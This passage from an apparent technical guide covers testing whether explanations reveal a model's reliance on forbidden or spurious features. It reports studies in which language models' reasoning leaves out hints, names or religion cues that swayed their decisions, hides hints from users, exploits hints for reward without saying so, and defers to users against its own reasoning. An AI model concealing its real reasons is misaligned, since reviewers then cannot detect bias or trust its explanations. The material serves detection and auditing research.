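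A study can build in the same check by giving participants a button that reruns the model with the feature changed. The designer then includes some cases in which the explanation shows a false zero. If 6 of the 30 explanations are wrong, someone who reads them all correctly and never presses the button gets 24 right. Scoring those six cases separately shows who relied on the explanation alone and keeps the designer from counting a software fault as a participant's mistake.

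Comparing several explanations is a weaker check. Disagreement between two methods is a good reason to run the model again, but agreement proves little, since all five methods in the cat-and-dog study highlighted the useless watermark. A better check is to run one method on both the suspect model and a model known to be clean. If the method highlights the tag in both, the highlight isn't evidence that the suspect model relied on it.

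Even that comparison needs care, because models that perform equally well can get different explanations. *Signal or noise?* reports that retraining a heart-recording classifier on the same data from a different random starting point produced attributions with an average correlation of only 0.52 with the original ones. The auditor should therefore compare several clean models to see how much their explanations vary, and recheck a score of zero for gender after each retraining.

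To test for proxies, an auditor needs records of many applicants that include the forbidden feature, in this case gender. The auditor can begin by trying to predict gender from the permitted inputs. In the career-break example, guessing "woman" for everyone with a break and "man" for everyone else is right 75% of the time if half the applicants are women. This shows that the permitted inputs contain information about gender, but not that the model's scores depend on it.

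For a linear model, the part of the gap between women and men that an input carries is

weight × (women's average − men's average)

Career breaks contribute −2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −1 point to the gap. For other models, the auditor can give every applicant the same value for the suspected proxy, rerun the model and see how much the gap shrinks.

If the women in the pool earn $5,000 less on average than the men, income also contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1 point. The formula treats the two inputs alike, though most people would accept income as a reason to refuse a loan and many would object to career breaks. Anyone building a test that includes proxies has to decide which permitted inputs count as proxies before computing the answer key, and tell the participants which ones they are.

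## Language models that explain themselves in words

A large language model takes a text prompt and returns text. For example, a lender can give it a loan application and ask for a decision with reasons. The forbidden-feature task needs few changes to work with such a model. The forbidden input is a cue in the prompt, such as a first name that signals gender or a hint at the answer. The explanation is the model's written reasoning. The answer key comes from running the prompt again without the cue.

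Attribution software calculates its numbers from the model by a fixed procedure, whereas stated reasoning is more text that the model generates, and it may leave out inputs that affected the answer. Researchers call reasoning that comes before the answer a chain of thought.

### One loan application, run many times

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, show two loan applications that differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) rejected one, treating the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem in its reasoning. It approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. The model did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

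The rerun suggests that the correct answer is "used", but a single rerun is unreliable because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. It can approve an application in one run and reject it in the next with nothing changed.

Suppose the model approves an application in 70% of runs with the sentence and in 40% without it. Then

effect of the cue = P(approve with cue) − P(approve without cue) = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

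If the designer runs each version once, the two decisions will differ 54% of the time, and in 12% of pairs the difference will be in the wrong direction. A cue with no effect can produce nearly as many differences. If the model approves half the time with either version, half of the pairs will differ. With 20 runs of each version, the estimate of 0.3 has a 95% margin of about ±0.29, so the interval barely excludes zero. With 100 runs of each, the margin is ±0.13.

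Even a precise estimate of the cue's effect applies to the prompt, not to a particular decision. If the model approves in about 70 of 100 runs with the cue sentence and about 40 of 100 without it, at least 30 of the 70 approvals depended on the cue, but nobody can tell which ones. The designer therefore needs a threshold, for example counting the cue as used if it shifts the probability by at least 0.2, and should ask participants whether the cue made the decision more likely.

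Many studies instead set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely word. Repeated runs then mostly give the same answer, although Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that some variation remains. The setting can also hide an effect, because a cue that lowers the chance of approval from 90% to 60% may leave the zero-temperature decision unchanged.

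A cue is harder to remove cleanly from a text than from a table. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills, and had five older models estimate a salary for each. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and assigned role. But the versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. On 300 résumés, the researchers kept the descriptions the same and changed only the name, title and pronouns. This change alone raised the estimate for the male versions in four of the eight combinations tested, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An answer key built from the full versions would attribute the adjectives' effect to gender, which is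 right only if the designer has decided to count the adjectives as proxies for gender.

### How often the reasoning leaves out the cue

The religion example comes from a larger search by Arcuschin and colleagues for influences that models don't mention. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed cues that might matter. Software produced pairs of inputs with and without each cue. They counted a cue as an unmentioned influence if it significantly shifted the approval rate and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

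Gender met this standard in five of the seven models for hiring and in five for loans. The search also found cues that few reviewers would have listed, such as a formal tone in loan applications. Most of the shifts were 2 to 5 percentage points. All the gender effects favored women, and all the racial effects favored minority applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the only 2023 model called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and that later models did the reverse. A reviewer who expects the older pattern may check the wrong decisions.

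The sentence about religion shifted approvals by 3.7 points over 2,500 applications, and the reasoning mentioned religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. That low rate is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because each version ran only once and some decisions could have differed by chance. The published p-value implies that decisions differed in about 350 pairs, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 were too, and religion had no influence in those 260 pairs for the reasoning to mention. The shift in approvals is still well established, but it is uncertain how often the reasoning left out a real influence.

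Studies that plant a hint have less trouble with this, because hints change answers far more often than a name does. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge (Claude Sonnet 4) read the reasoning and decided whether the model acknowledged relying on the hint.

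| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

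Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

These rates depend heavily on the hints and on how strict the judge is. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the original version of this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, their rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were blunter. Chen's team also found that when models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, this appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

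The approach goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer, or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to earlier examples, could sway a model without being mentioned in its reasoning. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) studied the influence of whole concepts in the question instead of hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matton and colleagues found explanations less faithful on ethical issues, which is discouraging for anyone checking for discrimination.

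Whether readers can spot a forbidden input also depends on which text they see. Many models write a long private chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the private texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A compliance employee who sees only that model's answers would learn nothing about the hint, and a test that showed participants the private text would overestimate how well that employee could detect its use.

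### Mentioning a cue is not the same as revealing its influence

A model's reasoning can mention a cue and still mislead the reader about whether the cue affected the decision. In Grok 4.1 Fast's loan decisions, the reasoning often described the applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention because they were looking for influences that the reasoning never mentions. A reader would reasonably conclude from it that the model did not use the applicant's background.

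Young's data show the same problem. An alternative scoring method counted any keyword match as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of judges. By that method, 97.3% of the reasoning acknowledged the professor hint. The figure was 53.9% under the stricter judge, which checked whether the answer depended on the hint. Much of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

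*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a text can be a true but incomplete account of what the model did. This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning fabricated. But an incomplete account doesn't help the compliance employee, who needs the missing detail, such as the weight on gender that the loan explanation left out.

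Counting mentions also doesn't measure false alarms, because most of these studies only look at prompts where the cue changed the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions the applicant's gender in 70% of the decisions that gender changed, and in 70% of those it didn't. The study would report 70%, which looks fairly good. But a reader who says "used" whenever the text mentions gender would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 70% each, and couldn't tell the two kinds of decision apart.

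*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) comes much closer to a real detection test, although the reader is another language model rather than a person. This monitor sees the prompt with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and then predicts the model's answer to the same prompt without the cue. A prediction that the answer changes is in effect a prediction that the cue mattered. Each question has only two options, so any change is a move towards the cue or away from it. As a control, a second monitor makes the same prediction without seeing the reasoning.

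Hase and Potts include prompts where the cue had no effect. One set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35% of the time and another set 16%, so a monitor that always said "no influence" would be right in 65% or 84% of cases. To avoid rewarding that, they use the score

√(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

which is zero for a monitor that always gives the same answer.

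On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor at first caught only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. The researchers then had the model rewrite its misleading reasoning to state the cue's influence, and trained it on the rewritten texts. After this training, the monitor caught 87% of such cases, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The model still follows the cues. In one example, when asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, the model reasons that it was, then writes that it will defer to the user's opinion and answers that it wasn't.

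The improvement carried over to cues not included in the training, but hardly at all to cues against an answer. When a comment in the prompt marked an option as incorrect, for example, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. If the same weakness affects lending decisions, it would be a problem, because reviewers worry most about cues that count against an applicant.

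### How well people read stated reasoning

The best evidence on human readers comes from simple arithmetic word problems. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took two models' reasoning on such problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked them to pick the only one the target depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

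One of their examples shows why. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without that sentence, the model went on to something else. Most readers would instead pick an earlier sentence, which states that each sprint is 60 m.

This is a harder question than whether a named cue mattered. The answer key also has the same flaw as the but-for test, since if two sentences both supply the number 60, it counts neither. The result still shows that people can't reconstruct from the text which parts the model depended on, but not that they would miss a plain statement that the applicant's gender counted against her.

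Explanations also make people more willing to accept what they read. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a model's answers. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% when the model was wrong. A fluent justification for a refusal could likewise make a reviewer more willing to accept it when they ought to be suspicious.

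None of these studies asked people to read a hiring, lending or medical decision and say whether a forbidden cue had changed it.

### Predicting behavior and detecting a cue

Several studies from 2026 are more favorable to self-explanations, but they measure something else. Mayne and colleagues ran counterfactual simulation on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other models predicted, for example, whether each of them would diagnose heart disease in a patient similar to one it had already judged. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

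(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. They also helped slightly more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

An explanation can score well on this measure and still omit a forbidden cue, because the cue may decide very few cases. Suppose a predictor gets 80 of 100 follow-up questions right without the explanation and 95 with it. The explanation eliminates 15 of the 20 errors, so it scores 75%. If the remaining five errors are the five cases that gender decided, the explanation has failed to reveal the model's use of gender, which is what the compliance employee wanted to know about.

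GPT-5.2 gave an explanation of this kind in a dilemma about a car that can't stop. Going straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, which would again kill the men. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.

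Mayne and colleagues checked whether protected characteristics caused such failures. In an income-prediction task, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their education or occupation did. This is mildly reassuring, but if sex seldom affected the model's answers on that task, the explanations seldom had an effect of sex to leave out. In that case, we can learn little from the finding about decisions in which sex did matter.

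Some of the benefit may come from information about the question rather than the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this by giving a judge one model's chain of thought on questions about short passages and asking it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and by 18.2 points on average when it predicted other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain could therefore have come from reasoning that revealed nothing specific to Llama. Reliance on a forbidden cue is specific to a model, so this general information can't reveal it.

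People gain less than judge models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A reviewer who becomes much more confident but barely more accurate is arguably worse off. The volunteers' predictions matched a judge model's only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so a judge model's success with an explanation is a weak guide to how much it will help people.

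### Asking the model for an edit

A reviewer who can run the model could ask for an explanation that is easier to check. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. In one example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a software job, then changes "Bachelor in Biology" to a computer science degree. The reviewer submits the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the result, and sees whether the model now accepts the candidate. In the paper's experiments, how often the edit changed the answer depended on the model and the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

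A successful edit shows that a different degree would have got the candidate the job, but it doesn't rule out that being a man would have too. The model chooses which edit to offer, and it may never offer one that would reveal reliance on gender, such as changing "women's chess club" to "chess club". The reviewer should ask for an edit to the forbidden cue, or make that edit directly and test the model without relying on its explanation.

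### Building a test with real decisions

The hardest part of a realistic test may be finding enough decisions in which the cue mattered. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names. The interval ran from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, and effects on individual applicants may cancel out in an average. Still, if a name decided one application in 200, a designer would have to test about 3,000 applications to find 15 cases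 for the "used" half of a balanced test, then confirm each with repeated runs.

The models also tended to recognize the test when the candidates in a ranking differed only in name, describing the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the candidates' qualifications varied as well, so the cases should look like ordinary applications.

Hints avoid the shortage, since Young's changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, but a leaked answer key is very different from a lending decision. Planting a bias in the model is a better compromise. To test their own software, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a hidden instruction to favor or penalize some feature, and told it either to admit this in its reasoning or to keep it secret. The software detected 34 of the 40 secret biases. For a study with people, planting a bias is the closest option to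 writing the model by hand, but the designer still has to rerun each case, because an instruction to penalize women won't change the outcome for a woman the model would have refused anyway.

The test then needs four kinds of case, so that searching the text for the cue isn't enough to pass:

| | Reasoning mentions the cue | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the decision | A careful reader can catch it | A reader who trusts the text will miss it |
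| Cue didn't change the decision | Someone searching for the word will raise a false alarm | A reader who trusts the text will be right |

If the four kinds of case are equally common, a participant who only looks for the cue word gets half of them right. To do better, the participant has to work out whether the text presents the cue as a reason, or notice that the stated reasons are too weak to support the decision.

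## Using explanations to debug and repair the model

To fix a model that relies on a forbidden or spurious feature, a team has to suspect the feature, confirm the suspicion, repair the model and check the repair. A forbidden-feature test measures only the first step, whether people who read an explanation suspect the right feature. It doesn't show whether they would rerun the model to confirm their suspicion, choose a sensible repair, or notice that the repair had made something else worse.

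*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a broader test, in which people see a faulty model's predictions and explanations and suggest changes, such as inputs to remove. Researchers then retrain the model and score the suggestions by how much its test performance improves. This is closer to what a developer wants from an explanation, but the score also depends on how well the retraining works. The test suits spurious features better than forbidden ones. If gender predicts repayment, a successful repair can lower the model's accuracy, and the people who found the problem would get a bad score.

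### Which faults people notice

Two years before their study of hospital tags, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted faults by where they arise and checked whether heatmaps exposed them (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020).

| Where the fault is | Example | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird is on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods marked the background |
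| Training data | 10% of the labels are wrong | Heatmaps for an image looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong |
| The model | Some of its trained weights go back to random values | Some methods, such as Guided Backprop, hardly reacted |
| Images after training | The model receives a kind of image it never trained on | Heatmaps looked similar to a suitable model's, though they ranked the pixels differently |

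Heatmaps exposed the spurious background but were unreliable for the other faults. For 13 of the 15 methods, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 with an ideal heatmap that marks only the background, and the other two methods scored below 0.08. The paper also reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.98, but these are based partly on comparing each method's heatmap with the same method's heatmap of the empty background.

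For wrong labels, ranking the training points looked more promising in a small trial. A reviewer who followed the ranking would check an average of 11% of the training images to find a mislabeled one, which is still about 950 of the 8,600 images.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of them with machine-learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether each model was ready to sell. These are the average ratings for a normal model and for one trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background:

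| Heatmap | Normal model | Model trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes that people relied mainly on the predictions and not on the heatmaps. That fits the results for the models with randomized labels or a reset layer, which got the breeds plainly wrong, but it fits the results for the model in the table less well. With two of the three methods, people rated that model well below the normal one, and most said that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected. With the third, Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the normal one. The odd backgrounds may also have made people suspicious, and every group saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed.

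Professionals also miss faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicts income, along with either SHAP or a GAM, and asked questions designed to bring out six issues. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the issue.

| Issue | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Someone had replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
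| Federal jobs appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The data dated from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

The first four are faults in the data, and the participants caught them in 11 of 44 chances. Participants could miss a fault even when the question named the feature. The question about the first fault asked directly how age related to income, but one participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

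Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with scrambled feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the other respondents, but they weren't significantly more likely to voice a suspicion, nor were they significantly less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready to deploy.

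Even an explanation that contains the answer may not help. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and excluded one. In the first task, participants chose which of two models was more likely to be right about each of 12 pictures. Both models were meant to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from wrong labels to detect cars and trucks. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. Some groups saw heatmaps only with the practice pictures, and others saw them with the test pictures too. One kind of heatmap, the "oracle", was artificial, and in the first task its highlighting always indicated the right answer.

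| Heatmap | When people saw it | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

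After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps. With about six people per group and margins of around 10 points, the study could have missed a useful gain. The written answers are more worrying. In the blur task, when the model had found no bus or train, blurring never changed its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. The heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to individual pictures and away from the pattern.

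Rong and colleagues' survey also shows that noticing a problem is easier than identifying it. In the study where people were 88.9% accurate at detecting discriminatory decisions, they described the bias correctly only 66.7% of the time. The three studies of whether people notice wrong predictions had mixed results. Detection was high in one and around half in another, and in the third, people who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting its mistakes. A developer who knows only that something is wrong can't choose a repair, so a debugging study should ask people to name the feature.

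### Confirming that the model uses the feature

In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (2021), Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li and colleagues recommend replacing a broad goal like "debug the model" with a narrow question, such as whether an image classifier relies on the presence of people in an image to detect tennis rackets.

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, answered that question by experiment. Their method, SPIRE, needs photographs with outlines of the objects in them. The model they tested detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without people. When they covered the people in photographs that contained both a person and a racket, the model's answer changed 63% of the time. In one example, a heatmap suggested that the model was ignoring the person, yet the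 model missed the racket once the person was gone.

They repeated the measurement for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. People then decide which of these patterns are spurious. The 29 include toothbrushes and people, even though people were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest. Conversely, in controlled tests with 13 pairs, five models showed little sign of relying on the second object even when it almost always accompanied the first. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

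Three papers from 2026 automate parts of this work:

| | What the software does | What people still do | How it confirms a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK* (text) | Proposes patterns, tests them and retrains the model | Decide whether a pattern is legitimate | Edits the pattern out and measures the change in the model's output |
| Bolaños and colleagues (audio) | Lists recurring sounds in the explanations | Judge the list and choose a repair | Compares one model's scores on clips with and without the sound |
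| *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (images) | Groups similar heatmaps and applies known repairs | Decide which groups show a shortcut | Uses shortcuts that the researchers planted |

In UNMASK, a language model proposes patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". UNMASK keeps a pattern only if statistical tests show that it is associated with a particular label in two separate sets of texts. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the edit significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the suspected label, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

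The method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data. It confirmed none for classifiers of film reviews, so the final test does reject candidates. However, when a text contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so it can credit one pattern with an effect that another caused.

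Bolaños and colleagues compared models trained on clips in which a target sound came with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter, with models trained without the companion. Each score below is the average of the share of target clips that the model recognized and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: clips with it | Clips without it | Trained without companion: clips with it | Clips without it |
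|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 85.6% |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

They count a shortcut as learned if the score in the first column is significantly higher than in the second, which was true of every pair except dog and clock. This comparison isn't perfect, because the clips with wind are different recordings from those without. Even the bird model trained without wind did 8 points better on the windy clips, so nearly half of the 18-point drop for the model trained with wind may come from differences between the recordings. For applause, the same check suggests that the 7.5-point drop understates how much the model relies on laughter.

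The software's list clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts, but it described wind only as "continuous sound". For the clean applause model, it listed "beep", which was probably music cut off abruptly, and "explosion", which was probably misidentified applause. Someone who trusted the list would have looked for shortcuts the model hadn't learned.

### Repairing the training data

Once SPIRE has found a spurious pattern, it adds edited photographs until the companion object no longer helps to predict the target. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs with rackets and 100 without, and people appear in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. The repair has three steps:

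1. Take photographs with both objects. Make 40 copies with the person covered and 40 with the racket covered.
2. Take photographs with neither. Make 40 copies with a racket added and 40 with a person added.
3. Retrain the model on the originals and the copies.

| Photographs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 |

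After the repair, half the photographs with people contain a racket, and so do half of those without. In SPIRE's version of this example, only half the copies with a gray box show a racket. Covering people with gray boxes only in photographs that contain rackets would be simpler, but every gray box would then appear with a racket, and the model could learn to look for gray boxes.

Plumb and colleagues tested the repair on all the shortcuts at once using average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with an object above those without. The score rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced test, where the companion does not help the model, and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original data. The gap in detecting objects with and without their companions shrank by about a seventh, so most of the model's reliance on companions seems to remain.

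The repair worked much better for a model that distinguished runways from streets partly by the airplanes. Its balanced score rose from 48.9 to 83.2, and its original score fell from 95.0 to 92.8.

### Switching off or penalizing a feature

Other repairs change how the model uses its features and leave the photographs alone. FIND (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020) is a method for repairing text classifiers. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal features, and bases its answer on them. People inspect which words activate each feature, and the software disconnects the features they consider irrelevant. The classifiers improved in experiments with biased and otherwise imperfect training data. The method depends on each feature having a recognizable meaning, because disconnecting one that mixes gender with job skills removes both.

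A penalty lets the training process reduce the dependence by itself. People mark the inputs that shouldn't matter, and training then minimizes

prediction error + λ × (sum of squared attributions for the marked inputs)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose a lender trains a model to match the old loan scores, which deduct a point from women. If half the applicants are women and no other input is related to gender, the new weight on gender is −0.25 / (0.25 + λ). With λ = 1 it is −0.2, and with λ = 10 it is about −0.02. The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so under the weight rule the repaired model still uses gender. For a single column in a table, deleting it is more reliable. Penalties are more useful for images, where the software can't delete a tag's pixels without putting something else there.

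Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five earlier repairs, including a penalty of this kind. Most helped when two objects nearly always appeared together. When the model had learned that one object ruled out the other, only one helped, and only mildly.

UNMASK uses a third approach, Deep Feature Reweighting. It sorts the training texts by label and by whether they contain the shortcut, takes the same number from each group, and retrains only the last layer of the network. In the balanced set, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so the retrained layer is likely to rely on it less. This improved accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on HANS, a test in which word overlap between two sentences is misleading. On a dataset of online comments, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 70.1%, the same as when people labeled the groups by hand.

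Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study compared five repairs under harsher conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Repairs based on explanations generally did better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. This method changes an image just enough to flip the model's answer, then adds the changed image to the training data. For example, if removing a copyright tag stops the model from recognizing a horse, the new image should keep the label "horse". A person or another model has to judge whether the image still shows a horse.

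The other four repairs require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried them with the true labels and with labels based on groups of similar heatmaps. The grouping software worked poorly on complex features and on shortcuts with very few exceptions, which are the cases where a team most needs it.

### When a repair fails or does harm

Deleting a feature can make the model rely on proxies for it. Suppose the lender deletes the gender column and fits a new linear model to the old scores by least squares. As in the earlier career-break example, half the applicants are women, and 60% of women and 10% of men have had a break. Income and debt are unrelated to gender or career breaks. Women make up 86% of the applicants with a break and 31% of those without, so the new model deducts 0.55 points for a break, which the old formula ignored. The average gap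 between women and men shrinks from 1 point to 0.27 points.

For a linear model, the share of the original effect that remains after deleting gender is R², the proportion of the variation in gender that the permitted inputs can predict. R² is 0.27 here, but it could be much higher with dozens of columns. At 0.8, deleting gender would remove only a fifth of the effect.

Alternatively, the lender can keep gender during training and then give every applicant the same value for it when using the model. In this example, the model then does not learn to penalize career breaks, and the gap closes completely. However, this requires gender data, which the lender may not be allowed to collect or use.

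A repair can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. If a biased questionnaire scores women 2 points too low, a model might use gender to add those points back. Setting the weight on gender to zero would then remove the correction and leave women's scores 2 points too low.

Removing a useful shortcut usually lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut worked. The audio models trained without the companion sound show what a complete repair might achieve. For liquid sounds, such a repair would gain 25 points on clips without speech and lose about 2 on clips with it. For applause, it would gain only 3 points on clips without laughter and lose 14 on clips with it. A team whose recordings mostly contain laughter could reasonably leave that shortcut in place, but a team doesn't have that choice when the law forbids using a feature.

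### Checking the repair

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a repair worked, since it can fall after a good repair and stay high after a failed one. Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy separately for photographs with both objects, with only one or the other, and with neither. They tested only on unedited photographs so that the model couldn't score well by recognizing gray boxes.

Each of these separate figures must be calculated from enough examples. If 1% of 200 validation images lack the shortcut, the team has only two images to judge the repair with, and the model's accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made choosing between repairs and tuning their settings unreliable. They also cite earlier benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the special methods, so a team should include an unrepaired model in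 the comparison.

A repair that penalizes attributions to a forbidden feature needs a check that doesn't use attributions. Training can make the attribution small on the training images while the model still responds to larger changes in the feature. A reviewer might then approve the model because the new heatmap no longer highlights the hospital tag on an X-ray. Covering the tag, or adding it to X-rays that didn't have one, and running the model again would show whether the tag still affects the prediction.
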